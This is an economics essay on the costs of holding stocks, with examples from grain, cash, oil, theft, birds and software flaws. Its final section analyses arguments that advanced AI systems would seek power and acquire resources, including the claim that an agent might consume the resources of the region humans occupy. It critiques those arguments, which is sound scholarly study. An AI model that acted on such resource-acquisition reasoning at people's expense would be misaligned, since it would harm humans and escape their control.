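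Brennan and Wright (1992), in *Futures Markets, Storage and Convenience Yield*, gave a different explanation. (This is Donna Brennan, not the Michael Brennan who posed the puzzle.) They modelled the wheat trade through the port of Kwinana in Western Australia, with 103 inland collection points, using detailed data on storage and transport costs. During the two-month harvest, trains are scarce and trucks lose time in queues, so moving grain costs more then than later. Suppose wheat sells at the port for 200 now and 198 later, and transport from a distant collection point costs 20 during the harvest and 12 afterwards. At the collection point, the wheat is worth 180 now and 186 later, so storing it may pay even though the port price is falling.

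When Brennan and Wright added up the stocks at all the collection points in their model and compared them with the port price, they obtained a curve like Working's, even though nobody in the model stored at a loss or received a convenience yield. Working's curve is therefore weak evidence for convenience yield, though the yield could still be above zero. The model assumes that everybody knows all prices and costs in advance, so it leaves out the need for a reserve against surprises. Data on total stocks can also be poor. According to Brennan and Wright, a US series on coffee stocks ended in 1984 after it turned negative.

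*Inventories and the Short-Run Dynamics of Commodity Prices* examines how stocks benefit the production and sale of copper, heating oil and lumber. These goods are highly uniform, which reduces the problem of adding up unlike stocks. The study finds that inventories may smooth production when prices are low or normal. When prices are temporarily high, inventories matter more for scheduling production and deliveries and for avoiding stockouts. This supports Kaldor's view that stocks are most useful when they are scarce.

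### Benefits with a threshold

Some stocks are useless until they reach a certain size. For example, an investor with just over half the votes in a company controls it, while one with slightly fewer may not. A higher holding cost affects such a stock very differently from one whose benefit grows gradually.

Suppose a stock is worth 100 a period if it has at least 500 units, and nothing otherwise. At a holding cost of 0.1 per unit each period, the best stock is 500 units, which costs 50 for a gain of 50. A smaller stock would be worth nothing, and a larger one would cost more without being worth more. At 0.3 per unit, 500 units cost 150, which is more than they are worth, so the best stock is zero. The next table compares this case with the earlier holder whose stock of x units is worth 10 ln x.

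| Holding cost per unit | Best stock if the benefit is 10 ln x | Best stock with a threshold at 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 500 |
| 0.19 | 53 | 500 |
| 0.21 | 48 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 33 | 0 |

With a threshold, the holding cost determines whether the holder accumulates at all, but not how much. Raising the cost from 0.01 to 0.19 has no effect on the stock, but raising it from 0.19 to 0.21 eliminates the stock. Someone who observed only small changes in the cost would probably conclude that the holder ignored it.

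Uncertainty about the threshold can make the holder accumulate more. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 400 and 600 units, each unit in that range adds 0.5 to the expected benefit. At a cost of 0.1 per unit, the holder should accumulate 600. But this raises the total cost, so the unit cost above which the holder should give up falls from 0.2 to about 0.17.

Reaching a threshold also takes time, and the holder pays to keep the stock along the way. If 10 units arrive each period, reaching 500 takes 50 periods and costs about 1,250 at a holding cost of 0.1 per unit per period. The gain of 50 a period takes another 25 periods to repay that. Decay could also keep the stock from ever reaching the threshold. At 5% decay per period, this inflow cannot raise the stock above the 200-unit ceiling from the first section, so the holder should not start accumulating, even if each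 unit costs almost nothing to keep.

### Cash when interest rates were negative

From 2012, several European central banks set interest rates below zero, and banks paid to keep part of their money at these central banks. Economists had long assumed that deposit rates could not fall below zero, because banknotes pay no interest and depositors would withdraw their money and keep it as cash.

Grasselli and Lipton (2018), in *On the Normality of Negative Interest Rates*, put the annual cost of storing, protecting and insuring cash at about 0.3% of its value. Counting notes and making payments in cash adds about 0.2%, so holding cash becomes cheaper than holding deposits only when deposit rates fall below about −0.5%. Kolcunova and Havranek (2018), in *Estimating the Effective Lower Bound for the Czech National Bank’s Policy Rate*, estimated that the lower limit on the Czech policy rate was between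 −1.6% and −1.1%. The main cost in their estimate was the lost convenience of electronic payments, not storage or insurance. They also cite a Canadian estimate of −0.75% to −0.25%.

Suppose a bank has 1 billion on deposit at −0.75% and holding cash costs 0.5% a year. The deposit costs 7.5 million a year and the cash would cost 5 million, so the bank would save 2.5 million a year by switching. If the cost per note stays the same as the stock grows, the bank would move everything it does not need for electronic payments, and only a shortage of notes or vault space would limit its cash. At −0.4%, it would move nothing. But if setting up a vault costs 10 million, the switch takes four years to pay off even at −0.75%, so the bank would also have to expect negative rates to last that long.

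People did not rush into cash when interest rates went below zero. Kolcunova and Havranek compared currency in circulation in Denmark, Switzerland, Sweden and Japan before and after the change and found no exceptional increase in any of them. In Sweden, the amount had been falling since 2007. By the time of the comparison, Denmark's rates had been negative for most of the previous four to five years.

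This is consistent with a lower limit well below zero, but it is a weak test of the exact figure. Most of these central banks applied the negative rate to only part of commercial banks' deposits, and commercial banks rarely charged small depositors. Several Czech banks charged 0.15% on additional deposits once a customer's balance exceeded 100 million crowns, which is less than Grasselli and Lipton's estimate of the annual cost of storing cash. Few depositors therefore had much to gain from switching to cash. National totals could also hide hoarding by a few banks or pension funds, since even a large hoard would be small compared with all the notes in circulation.

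### When space runs out

A limit on storage space can stop a stock from growing when holding costs do not, as it does in Trofimov's model. *Estimating the Competitive Storage Model with Stochastic Trends in Commodity Prices* (2020) uses a version of the Deaton–Laroque model with such a limit, which Oglend and Kleppe introduced in 2017. In this version too, the price can drop sharply once storage is full.

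In the two-year example, traders store between 5.2 and 10 units, depending on the holding cost. If the warehouses have room for only 5 units, traders fill them at all of those costs, so raising the fee from 5 to 15 no longer changes the stock. With free storage and no interest, today's price is 70 and next year's is expected to be 90, so a trader would pay 20 for room to store one more unit. If supply rises from 120 to 130, today's price falls from 70 to 50. Without the limit on space, it would have fallen only from 80 to 70.

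With enough supply, the price in this example could go below zero. If supply is 160 and traders store 5 units, consumers have to take 155, but they want only 150 when the good is free. The price of grain can't go below zero because owners can throw grain away for free, but they can't simply pour away crude oil, so they may have to pay somebody to take it.

This happened on 20 April 2020, when the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for oil. The US futures contract for May required delivery of 1,000 barrels at Cushing, Oklahoma. Its price opened near $17 a barrel, fell as low as −$40.32 and settled at −$37.63, according to *Negative Oil & Nickel Squeeze* (Zimbidis and Sircar, 2026). Stocks at Cushing had risen from 55.0 to 59.7 million barrels in the week to 17 April. The table uses closing prices from *Black to Negative* (Martin and Birchall, 2020).

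| Delivery month | 17 April | 20 April | 21 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | $18.27 | −$37.63 | $10.01 |
| June | $25.03 | $20.43 | $11.57 |
| July | $29.42 | $26.28 | $18.69 |

On 20 April the June price was about $58 a barrel above the May price. Anyone with an empty tank at Cushing and the means to take delivery could have been paid to accept a barrel in May and sold it for June delivery, gaining that difference before costs. Martin and Birchall attribute the negative May price to full tanks at Cushing and a shortage of other storage, such as tankers. They write that the cost of storing another barrel "suddenly explodes" once space runs out.

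Much of that gap probably came from forced sales. Many investors held May contracts but could not take delivery, so they had to sell before the contracts expired, whatever the price. Zimbidis and Sircar calculate that traders closed about 88% of the outstanding May contracts on 20 April. The sellers included the Bank of China, which had bought contracts to back an investment product for its retail customers. By the next day the May price was back above zero, although the tanks can hardly have emptied overnight. The gap between the June and July prices is probably a better measure of the shortage of space. It widened from $4.39 on 17 April to $7.12 on 21 April, a far smaller increase than the jump in the May–June gap.

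Limited space also gives large producers more control over prices. Achdou, Bertucci and colleagues (2020), in *A class of short-term models for the oil industry addressing speculative storage*, model an oil cartel, smaller competing producers, and traders whose storage space holds only about 5–7% of a year's production. While the tanks are partly full, traders soften price changes. When the tanks are full, traders cannot buy more, so the cartel can drive down the price by producing more, which discourages its competitors from investing. When the tanks are empty, the cartel can raise the price by producing less. In the simulations, these limits generate cycles with sudden price jumps, even without random shocks to supply or demand.

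## Theft, seizure and predation as holding costs

Owners can lose a stock to theft, seizure or predation. The first section treated this risk as a fixed probability h per period, but in practice it often depends on how much the owner holds. It can then limit the stock far more tightly than interest or storage fees do, or give the owner a reason to hold more.

### When every unit faces the same risk

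If each unit has a chance h of disappearing in a given period, a stock of x units loses hx on average, just as it would at a decay rate of h, so a risk-neutral holder can treat theft and decay alike. For the household that spends 12,000 a year and pays 2 for each withdrawal, a 2% annual risk of theft raises the cost of holding cash from 4% to 6%. Under the square-root rule, its average balance falls by 18%, from 548 to 447.

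The average loss is the same whether thieves take 5% of the stock each period or have a 5% chance each period of taking all of it. With 100 units, both average 5 units per period. A risk-averse holder would mind the chance of losing everything more, and so would keep a smaller stock.

Steady decay also limits how large a stock can grow, while a risk of total loss does not. In the first section, deliveries of 10 units per period and 5% decay stopped a stock from growing beyond 200. Suppose instead that nothing decays, but each period there is a 5% chance of losing the whole stock just before the delivery. The long-run average is still 200, but the stock grows by 10 units every period until a loss wipes it out, so it is above 200 about 36% of the time and above 500 about 8% of the time.

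### When a larger stock is more likely to be lost

A large stock is harder to hide and more worth stealing. Mejia and Restrepo (2016) argue in *Crime and conspicuous consumption* that even goods thieves can't carry off may attract them, because criminals can infer from an expensive, visible purchase that its owner is rich. In their model, property crime therefore makes people buy fewer visible goods.

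Suppose the chance of losing the whole stock is h = 0.001x per period, so it is 5% at 50 units and 10% at 100. Each unit is worth 1, other holding costs are 0.1 per unit, and the stock is again worth 10 ln x per period to its holder. The expected loss is 0.001x × x = 0.001x², so one more unit adds 0.002x to it. The best stock is where

10/x = 0.1 + 0.002x,

which gives 50 units instead of 100.

At 50 units, the risk adds 0.1 to the cost of holding the last unit. Half of that is the 5% chance of losing the unit itself. The other half is there because the extra unit makes losing the rest slightly more likely. If the risk were 5% at any size, the holder would count only the first half and keep 67 units. To predict how much people will hold, we therefore need to know how the risk changes with the size of the stock, as well as how often people lose their stocks.

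The holder often stands to lose more than the stock. A smuggler caught by the police loses the goods, future income and perhaps freedom. If the losses beyond the goods are worth another 200, the expected loss rises by 0.001x × 200 = 0.2x, and the condition becomes 10/x = 0.3 + 0.002x. The best stock falls to about 28 units. At that level the chance of being caught is 2.8% per period, lower than before, even though the risk now restricts the stock much more.

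The holder could also split the stock between several hiding places. If each hoard's chance of discovery is proportional to its size and discoveries are independent, ten equal hoards cut the expected loss of goods to a tenth. When only the goods are at risk, the best total rises from 50 units to 85. But splitting hardly helps a holder who would lose the further 200 if any hoard were found, because with ten hoards, each a tenth as likely to be found, the chance of at least one discovery is about the same. The best total then rises only from 28 units to 33.

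### When size buys safety

A larger stock can also make its holder safer. A walled town with plenty of grain can outlast a siege, so attackers are less likely to attempt one. Suppose the town would lose 1,000 if it fell, and the chance of this is 0.1·e^(−x/100) per period with x units of grain in store. That is 10% with no grain, 3.7% with 100 units and 1.4% with 200. Leaving aside the loss of the grain itself, the town should add to its store until

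10/x + e^(−x/100) = 0.1,

where the second term is the reduction in expected loss from one more unit. The solution is about 275 units. At that size the last unit's everyday use is worth only 0.036, a good deal less than it costs to hold, and the other 0.064 comes from the added safety.

The table compares these cases at different holding costs. In the third column, only the stock itself is at risk.

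| Holding cost per unit | Best stock without risk | Best stock if risk rises with size | Best stock if size buys safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 50 | 275 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 68 | 1,004 |

A risk of loss that rises with the size of the stock matters most when other holding costs are low. When those costs are 1, the risk makes almost no difference, but at 0.01 it cuts the stock from 1,000 units to 68. If they fell to zero, the holder would stop at 71 units, whereas without the risk there would be no limit. The safety motive, by contrast, has its largest proportional effect when holding costs are high. At a cost of 0.01, the town would already store enough grain for everyday reasons to be safe.

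Risk can also fall as a stock grows, because protection has a fixed cost. Suppose a warehouse faces a 3% annual risk of theft, and a guard who costs 400 a year would cut it to 0.5%. The guard saves 2.5% of the stock's value each year, so the owner should hire one only if the stock is worth more than 16,000. Theft costs the owner of a smaller, unguarded stock 3% of its value a year, while theft and the guard together cost the owner of a stock worth 40,000 only 1.5%. A rich holder can therefore face a lower holding cost per unit than a poor one.

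Protecting property uses resources that could have gone into growth. *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) models a family that faces predators over many generations. Once the family finds it worthwhile to deter them, its property is secure, but it accumulates capital more slowly than earlier generations that tolerated predation.

### Cash theft in Italy

Theft can cost people who hold cash more than the interest they forgo. Alvarez and Lippi included theft in the holding cost when they studied Italian households, and *Supplement to “Financial Innovation and the Transactions Demand for Cash”* (2009) explains how they estimated it. They began with a survey that asked people aged 14 or older about crimes they had suffered in 2002, then multiplied the rate for each crime by the share of cases in which the thief took cash.

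| Crime | Victims in 2002 | Share of cases in which cash was taken | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-snatching | 0.4% | 49% | 0.20% |
| Pickpocketing | 1.4% | 61% | 0.85% |
| Other theft | 2.2% | 37% | 0.81% |
| Robbery | 0.3% | 59% | 0.18% |

The total is about 2.0% a year. They then used records of bag-snatching and pickpocketing to extend the estimate to 103 provinces and to other years. For 2004 the national estimate was about 2.2%, while bank deposits paid 0.7%, so theft made up about three quarters of the combined 2.9% cost of holding cash. Under the square-root rule, a household facing this combined cost would hold about half as much cash as one that lost only the interest.

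Theft also weakened the effect of the fall in deposit interest since 1993, which on its own would have nearly tripled the best cash balance. If the risk of theft stayed at about 2.2%, the total holding cost fell only from 8.3% to 2.9%, and the best balance rose by about 70%.

The theft figure is rough because it measures how often people lose some cash, which equals the share of cash lost only if each victim loses the whole balance. A pickpocket doesn't get the banknotes a victim keeps at home, so the true cost may be lower. Comparisons between countries also depend heavily on the source. Alvarez and Lippi used a similar method to estimate a risk of about 4% for the United States in 2005, twice the Italian figure. Police records for 2001 put the two countries closer together, at 1.9% and 1.3%.

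### The risk that holders expect

People decide how much stock to keep based on the risk they expect, which may be far from the actual risk. Butinda, Lameke and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of African Traditional Religion for Economic Behavior*, collected daily records from 44 beer sellers in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Thieves struck on about 1.9% of days and took 15 bottles on average, but on about 9.3% of days the sellers said they were certain of a theft the next day. They kept small stocks and ran out of at least one brand on nearly 12% of days. They estimated that an average stockout lost them about $23 in sales, more than a typical day's revenue.

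Many of the sellers believed that a traditional ritual could protect their shops. The researchers paid for every seller to attend one, in random order over about a month in 2017, so that they could compare sellers who had already attended with those still waiting. Actual theft did not change. But sellers who believed in the rituals became less likely to expect a theft, bought more stock, ran out less often and made higher profits. The researchers found none of these effects among non-believers, which suggests that neither the trip to town nor the researchers' attention was the cause. Still, there were only 14 non-believers, and they may have differed from the believers in other ways.

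Fear of theft also affects which goods people choose to have. *The fruits (and vegetables) of crime* (Dyer, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 585 farmers in 76 Kenyan villages. Farmers in some villages could hire a watchman for six weeks at about a tenth of the normal wage, and 87% did so, compared with 15% in the other villages. Farmers who got this offer were 14 percentage points more likely to report that better security had led them to try a new crop or give more land to one, and their output per acre was worth 15% more.

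Most of the extra output came from crops that thieves rarely take. One explanation is that farmers no longer had to stay near their vulnerable plots and could work on others. If so, part of the cost of theft is the time people spend guarding their property, which a count of stolen goods would not include. At the full wage, though, hiring a watchman cost an individual farmer more than the farmer gained.

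### Body fat in small birds

A small bird stores energy as fat, which keeps it alive through a cold night or a day without food. But a heavier bird takes off more slowly and must spend more time feeding in the open, where a hawk can catch it. The biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston analysed this tradeoff in *The value of fat reserves and the tradeoff between starvation and predation* (1990). A bird that maximises its chance of survival should put on fat until another gram would increase the risk from predators as much as it reduces the risk of starving.

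Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bird with x grams of fat has a 0.5·e^(−2x) chance of starving over the winter, and that each gram adds 5 percentage points to its chance of being caught. If we simply add the two risks, the total is lowest at about 1.5 grams. If hawks become more common and each gram adds 10 points, the best reserve falls to about 1.15 grams. If each gram still adds 5 points but food becomes less reliable, so that the chance of starving is 0.5·e^(−x), the best reserve rises to about 2.3 grams.

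Sparrowhawks disappeared from much of England around 1960 because of pesticides, and later returned. Andrew Gosler, Jeremy Greenwood and Christopher Perrins reported in *Predation risk and the cost of being fat* (1995) that great tits were heavier in winter while the hawks were absent and lighter once they came back. The study was observational, so other changes over those decades could have contributed. In a 1990 experiment, Jan Ekman and Mikael Hake found that greenfinches carried larger reserves when their feeding success was unpredictable.

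Later experiments with predators gave conflicting results. In 1998 Karl Lilliendahl published *Yellowhammers get fatter in the presence of a predator*, but in 1999 Luis Carrascal and Vicente Polo found that coal tits lost weight when they were chased. One possible reason for the difference is that a hawk also interrupts feeding, which makes food less reliable. In the invented example, if the hawks double the danger of each gram and also make food less reliable, the best reserve is 1.6 grams, slightly more than before they came. More predators can therefore raise or lower reserves, and a finding in one species may not apply to another.

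### Holding or using

A holder who fears losing a stock can also use it sooner. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) reduces many such choices to one rule, which is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and act when the two rates are equal. The discount rate includes the risk of losing the reward. Suppose a case of wine gains value at 12% a year at first, and this rate halves every seven years. With interest of 4% and no other costs, the owner should sell after about 11 years, when growth has fallen to 4%. A 2% annual risk of theft raises the discount rate to 6%, so the owner should sell after seven years.

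An owner may not know the risk of loss. If some cellars are safe and others are not, a case of wine that has survived for ten years is probably in one of the safer ones. Tannira and Bettencourt show that the average risk for the surviving wine falls with time. In one standard model, a risk that starts at 10% a year drops to 5% after ten years. So if the owner doesn't know how safe the cellar is, each year the wine survives is more reason to keep waiting.

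An owner has an additional reason to use a stock quickly if only large stocks attract seizure. *Resource management under endogenous risk of expropriation* (Rodriguez Acosta, 2018) models an oil owner who may face a hostile new government. Seizing the oil has a fixed political cost, so the government leaves the field alone once little enough remains. Suppose the field holds 100 million barrels, seizure is worthwhile only above 50 million, interest is 5%, and a hostile government has a 5% chance of taking power each year. Suppose also that total income rises with the square root of output, so pumping faster lowers the income per barrel.

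With these figures, the paper's formulas imply that an owner facing no risk of seizure would pump 10% of the remaining oil a year. If the government might seize the field whatever its size, the owner would pump 20%. If the field would be safe once it was down to 50 million barrels, the owner would start at 30%, speed up to 40% just before reaching that level, and then drop to 10%.

Slightly better protection makes this worse. If seizure became politically harder and the safe level rose to 60 million barrels, the owner would start at a rate of 32%, because the safe level would be closer. The rate would fall to 10% immediately only if the protection covered the whole field.

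An owner who fears that the government will seize an oil field has reason to pump the oil sooner, if the wells and pumps are already in place. Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, point out that a government can seize the equipment too, so an investor who fears seizure may never build it. Felling trees requires little equipment. Insecure ownership should therefore speed up deforestation but could slow down oil production.

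They tested this with an index of how secure ownership was in each country, based on how type of government and political violence were related to investment. In countries where the index was one standard deviation higher, companies drilled about 46% more wells and produced about 25% more oil relative to reserves. The change in forest area between 1980 and 1985 was also 2.3 percentage points more favourable in these countries, about half the size of the average change.

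The ownership risk index varies mainly between countries, so it may partly reflect other differences between them. When Bohn and Deacon followed each of 25 oil producers over time, they found a significant effect of ownership risk in only seven. When risk rose, production slowed in four of these and sped up in the other three, Iran, Iraq and Oman. Faster production is expected if the wells already exist and the owner wants to get the oil out before losing it.

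Using some resources also puts them at risk. Governments keep secret stocks of software flaws that the software's makers don't know about, and using a flaw may reveal it. In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev used two probabilities to model the choice between using a flaw now and waiting. Persistence is the chance that an unused flaw will still work next period, and stealth is the chance that a flaw used now will still work next period. The gain from using a flaw, which they call the stakes, varies from period to period.

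Let V be what the flaw is worth before the holder knows the current stakes. Leaving out interest, using it brings the stakes plus stealth × V, and waiting brings persistence × V. The holder should therefore use it when the stakes exceed

(persistence − stealth) × V.

The table assumes that the stakes are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

| Persistence | Stealth | Value of the flaw (V) | Lowest stakes that justify use |
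|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 122 | 84 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 94 | 57 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 75 | 23 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 150 | 45 |

A software flaw that is likely to last is worth saving for an important occasion. If it may soon stop working even if unused, the holder should use it even when less is at stake. A stealthier flaw is more valuable, but it is also worth using at lower stakes because use is less likely to destroy it. If the flaw is just as likely to survive being used as being left unused, waiting does nothing to preserve it. The model leaves out the harm the flaw does to everyone else who runs the software, and the chance that a rival finds it and uses it first.

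*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 such flaws and estimated that they stayed publicly unknown for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became known within about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The simplest model of loss, a constant yearly risk, fits these figures quite well. With a risk of about 13.5% a year, a quarter of the flaws would be known after 2.0 years and a quarter would still be unknown after 9.6.

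Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a given stockpile within a year. In 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a rediscovery rate of 15% to 20% a year for flaws in browsers and other widely used software. The difference affects whether a government should keep a flaw secret or report it to the software's maker. At 5.7% a year, a flaw has a 75% chance of lasting five years without anyone else finding it; at 20%, the chance is 33%.

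## Why AI systems are expected to acquire resources, and what the arguments assume about cost

Households keep cash to pay bills and shops keep goods to sell, but the benefit a future AI system would get from a stock of money or computing power is harder to specify, because nobody knows what it will be trying to achieve. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that, whatever their goals, most highly capable systems would have reason to protect themselves, preserve those goals and gather resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. His standard example is a system whose only goal is to make paperclips, which would gather resources because they would help it make more paperclips.

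As Bostrom states the thesis, having resources would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals. His statement leaves out what the resources cost to acquire or keep. Later authors put the argument into mathematical form, which makes its assumptions about cost easier to find.

### Resources that cost nothing to keep

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent in a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent assigns some of its resources to each region and chooses an action there, which may use up resources or produce new ones. Unassigned resources remain available at the next step. The agent stops after a finite number of steps and cares only about the final state of the regions.

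Every part of the holding cost is therefore zero. Nothing decays, nobody charges for storage or seizes anything, and the agent forgoes no interest because it does not care when it reaches its goal. Acquiring resources can still have a cost, because the agent may use up some resources to obtain others.

The theorems concern "cheap lunches", Benson-Tilsen and Soares's term for a series of actions in a region that returns all the resources it uses and also produces new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. The formal definition also requires each action to return what it used by the next step. A panel that takes a year to return its energy qualifies only if a step lasts at least a year, so the model leaves out the cost of waiting.

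Suppose the agent does not care what happens in a region that offers a cheap lunch. If its best plan leaves enough resources free to take the cheap lunch, taking it is at least as good as leaving it. If the new resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere, every optimal strategy involves taking resources from the region. An agent that does care about the region will still take its resources if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in that region.

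Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1. It can burn a bit, which destroys the bit and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent does not care about one region, and the other regions start with enough 0s, it burns all or all but one of the bits in the region it does not care about.

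A holding cost on stored energy would make little difference here. The agent could leave bits unburnt in the region, where they would incur no holding cost, and burn each one just before it needed the energy. It would still consume the region unless storing a unit for one step cost more than a changed bit was worth. A holding cost limits how much an agent stores at one time, which may be far less than it uses in total. Similarly, a household in the Baumol–Tobin model holds less cash when interest rates rise but spends just as much.

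Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that to argue that a superintelligent system with no preferences about humans would leave them alone, one must show that the resources in the region humans occupy are not worth the cost of acquiring them. They find this implausible because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules in living matter. On these figures, the living matter holds only as much energy as ten days of sunlight. Most of the gain would come from collecting sunlight year after year, which requires maintaining equipment.

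They add that more plentiful energy elsewhere in space is not enough reason for the agent to leave a region alone, because it could take both. This applies the marginal rule from the first section to one more region. The gain from another region depends on what the agent already has. In the toy universe, energy keeps its value until the agent runs out of 0s to change. But in the 10 ln x example, each unit adds less than the one before, so an agent that already had plenty might leave another region alone.

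The price condition also applies to trade, so an agent in this model trades with humans only while trading brings in more than taking resources by force would.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that designers choose how much weight the agent gives to each region. If they gave the human region a large weight, the same theorems would imply that the agent moves resources into it. He also suggests bounding the agent's utility, which would make large transfers less attractive. A bound would work much like a falling marginal benefit, since past some point more resources could add almost nothing.

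### Power as reachable options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If γ is the discount factor, the power of a state s is

((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward the agent cannot influence, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

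Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can move immediately to either of two states and stay there, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards. With n such states to choose from, the power is n/(n + 1), or 0.91 for ten states and 0.99 for a hundred. Even without costs, each additional state adds less power than the one before.

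Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain symmetries, actions that lead to more options are optimal for most reward functions. Here "most" means that, among all the ways of rearranging the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the action with more options as favour the other. Suppose an agent can go left, to one place, or right, to any of n places. Its favourite place is on the right with probability n/(n + 1), so it usually goes right, but it does so to reach that one place and has no use for the others.

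Keeping options costs nothing in this model. One could include upkeep in the rewards, but rearranging the rewards would then move the upkeep to other states too. A cost that always falls on the side with more options breaks the symmetry that the proof relies on. The table shows how often a very patient agent would go right if each step spent on the right carried a cost.

| Cost per step on the right | 2 places on the right | 10 places | 100 places |
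|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 41% | 49% |

The majority disappears at a cost of about 0.17 with two places on the right, and at about 0.41 with ten. Once the cost reaches 0.5, the average reward of a place, no number of places on the right can restore the majority.

A one-off cost, by contrast, would not affect the choices of an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future, as the agents in some of the theorems do. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with a discount factor γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Agents this patient would give little weight to the one-off cost of acquiring a resource, but full weight to the continuing cost of keeping it.

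The conjecture goes beyond what they proved, since their model contains no stock of resources. They also show that the action leading to more power can be suboptimal for most reward functions. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

An agent has more reason to keep spare options if its needs change. Suppose each place's reward changes at random every period, and the agent can choose only among places it has paid to keep available. The nth place adds 1/(n(n + 1)) to its average reward, so the agent should keep 9 places if each costs 0.01 and 99 if each costs 0.0001. The number worth keeping is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per place, as the cash balance is to the square root of the interest rate in the Baumol–Tobin model.

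### When more options cannot hurt

Both models assume that an agent can always ignore an option it does not need. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state only that if an agent gains new options while its old ones remain available, at the same value and no extra cost, the best result it can achieve cannot get worse. That result may not get better either, and a trained system may not use the new options well.

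In practice, acquiring resources may take time, change the environment or provoke a response. Suppose an agent's best existing plan is worth 100, and a new machine would allow a plan worth 104. If the machine is free and available at once, the agent should take it. If the agent has to wait a year for it and interest is 5%, the new plan is worth about 99 today. If acquiring the machine creates a 5% chance that somebody will seize everything the agent has, the new plan is worth 98.8 on average. Acquiring the machine could also use up parts that the old plan needed, so the agent could no longer fall back on it.

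Upkeep works slightly differently. If the machine costs 6 to keep until the plan is complete, the new plan is worth 98. But if the agent can discard the machine for free, receiving one as a gift cannot hurt it, because it can still follow the old plan. Upkeep then limits what the agent keeps. If disposal isn't free, even a gift can leave the agent worse off, as with the oil contracts of April 2020.

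Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* points out that an ability that costs nothing is never a disadvantage, but that this is as true of having birthday candles or being able to dance the Macarena as it is of having power. The costless case therefore gives little reason to expect superintelligent machines to acquire any of these. If holding resources has a positive cost, anyone arguing that AI systems will accumulate them has to identify resources useful enough to be worth keeping.

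Gallow also doubts that having more options is always an advantage, because choosing among them takes more thought and other people may resent whoever has them. Turner and colleagues describe a related problem, in which there are so many possible actions that an agent has almost no chance of finding the few that lead to certain states. Those options add to the agent's power under Turner and colleagues' definition, but are of no practical use until the agent finds them.

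### Comparing positions by power

Money and computing power are useful for different things, so it may be impossible to tell which of two agents is more powerful without knowing their goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may have limited predictive value, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing a lot about its final goals. He considers the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

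Positions can be compared by what they make possible. An agent with 200 units of money can do everything it could have done with 100, provided it can discard the extra 100. But 200 units of money and 100 units of computing power each allow something the other does not. An agent with near-absolute power could bring about almost any outcome, including nearly everything either of those stocks would allow, so its position is better than either for almost any goal.

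Holding costs make it harder to rank agents by their resources. Suppose one agent has 200 servers and another has 100, and each server needs electricity. If the first agent has to keep its servers running, it has more computing power but less electricity for other uses, so which agent is better off again depends on their goals.

### Useful to have, worth pursuing

A resource that would help an agent may still not be worth the effort of getting it. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but does not try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and might fail. A superintelligent system that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

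Some defenders reply that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligent system much less than it costs a human. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about the system's desires. This answer is only partly convincing, because an agent's goals affect how much it minds giving up electricity but not how much electricity a server uses, and a more capable system might well obtain that electricity more cheaply.

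Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad writes that he would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

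He argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not establish the strongest claim. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. With enough of these states, the theorem implies that entering the network is optimal for most reward functions. If a sophisticated agent would see that all the states are much alike, then the number of states does not reliably predict what agents do. In the earlier example, power rose from 1/2 to 2/3 because the two places had independent rewards. If both always had the same reward, power would have stayed at 1/2.

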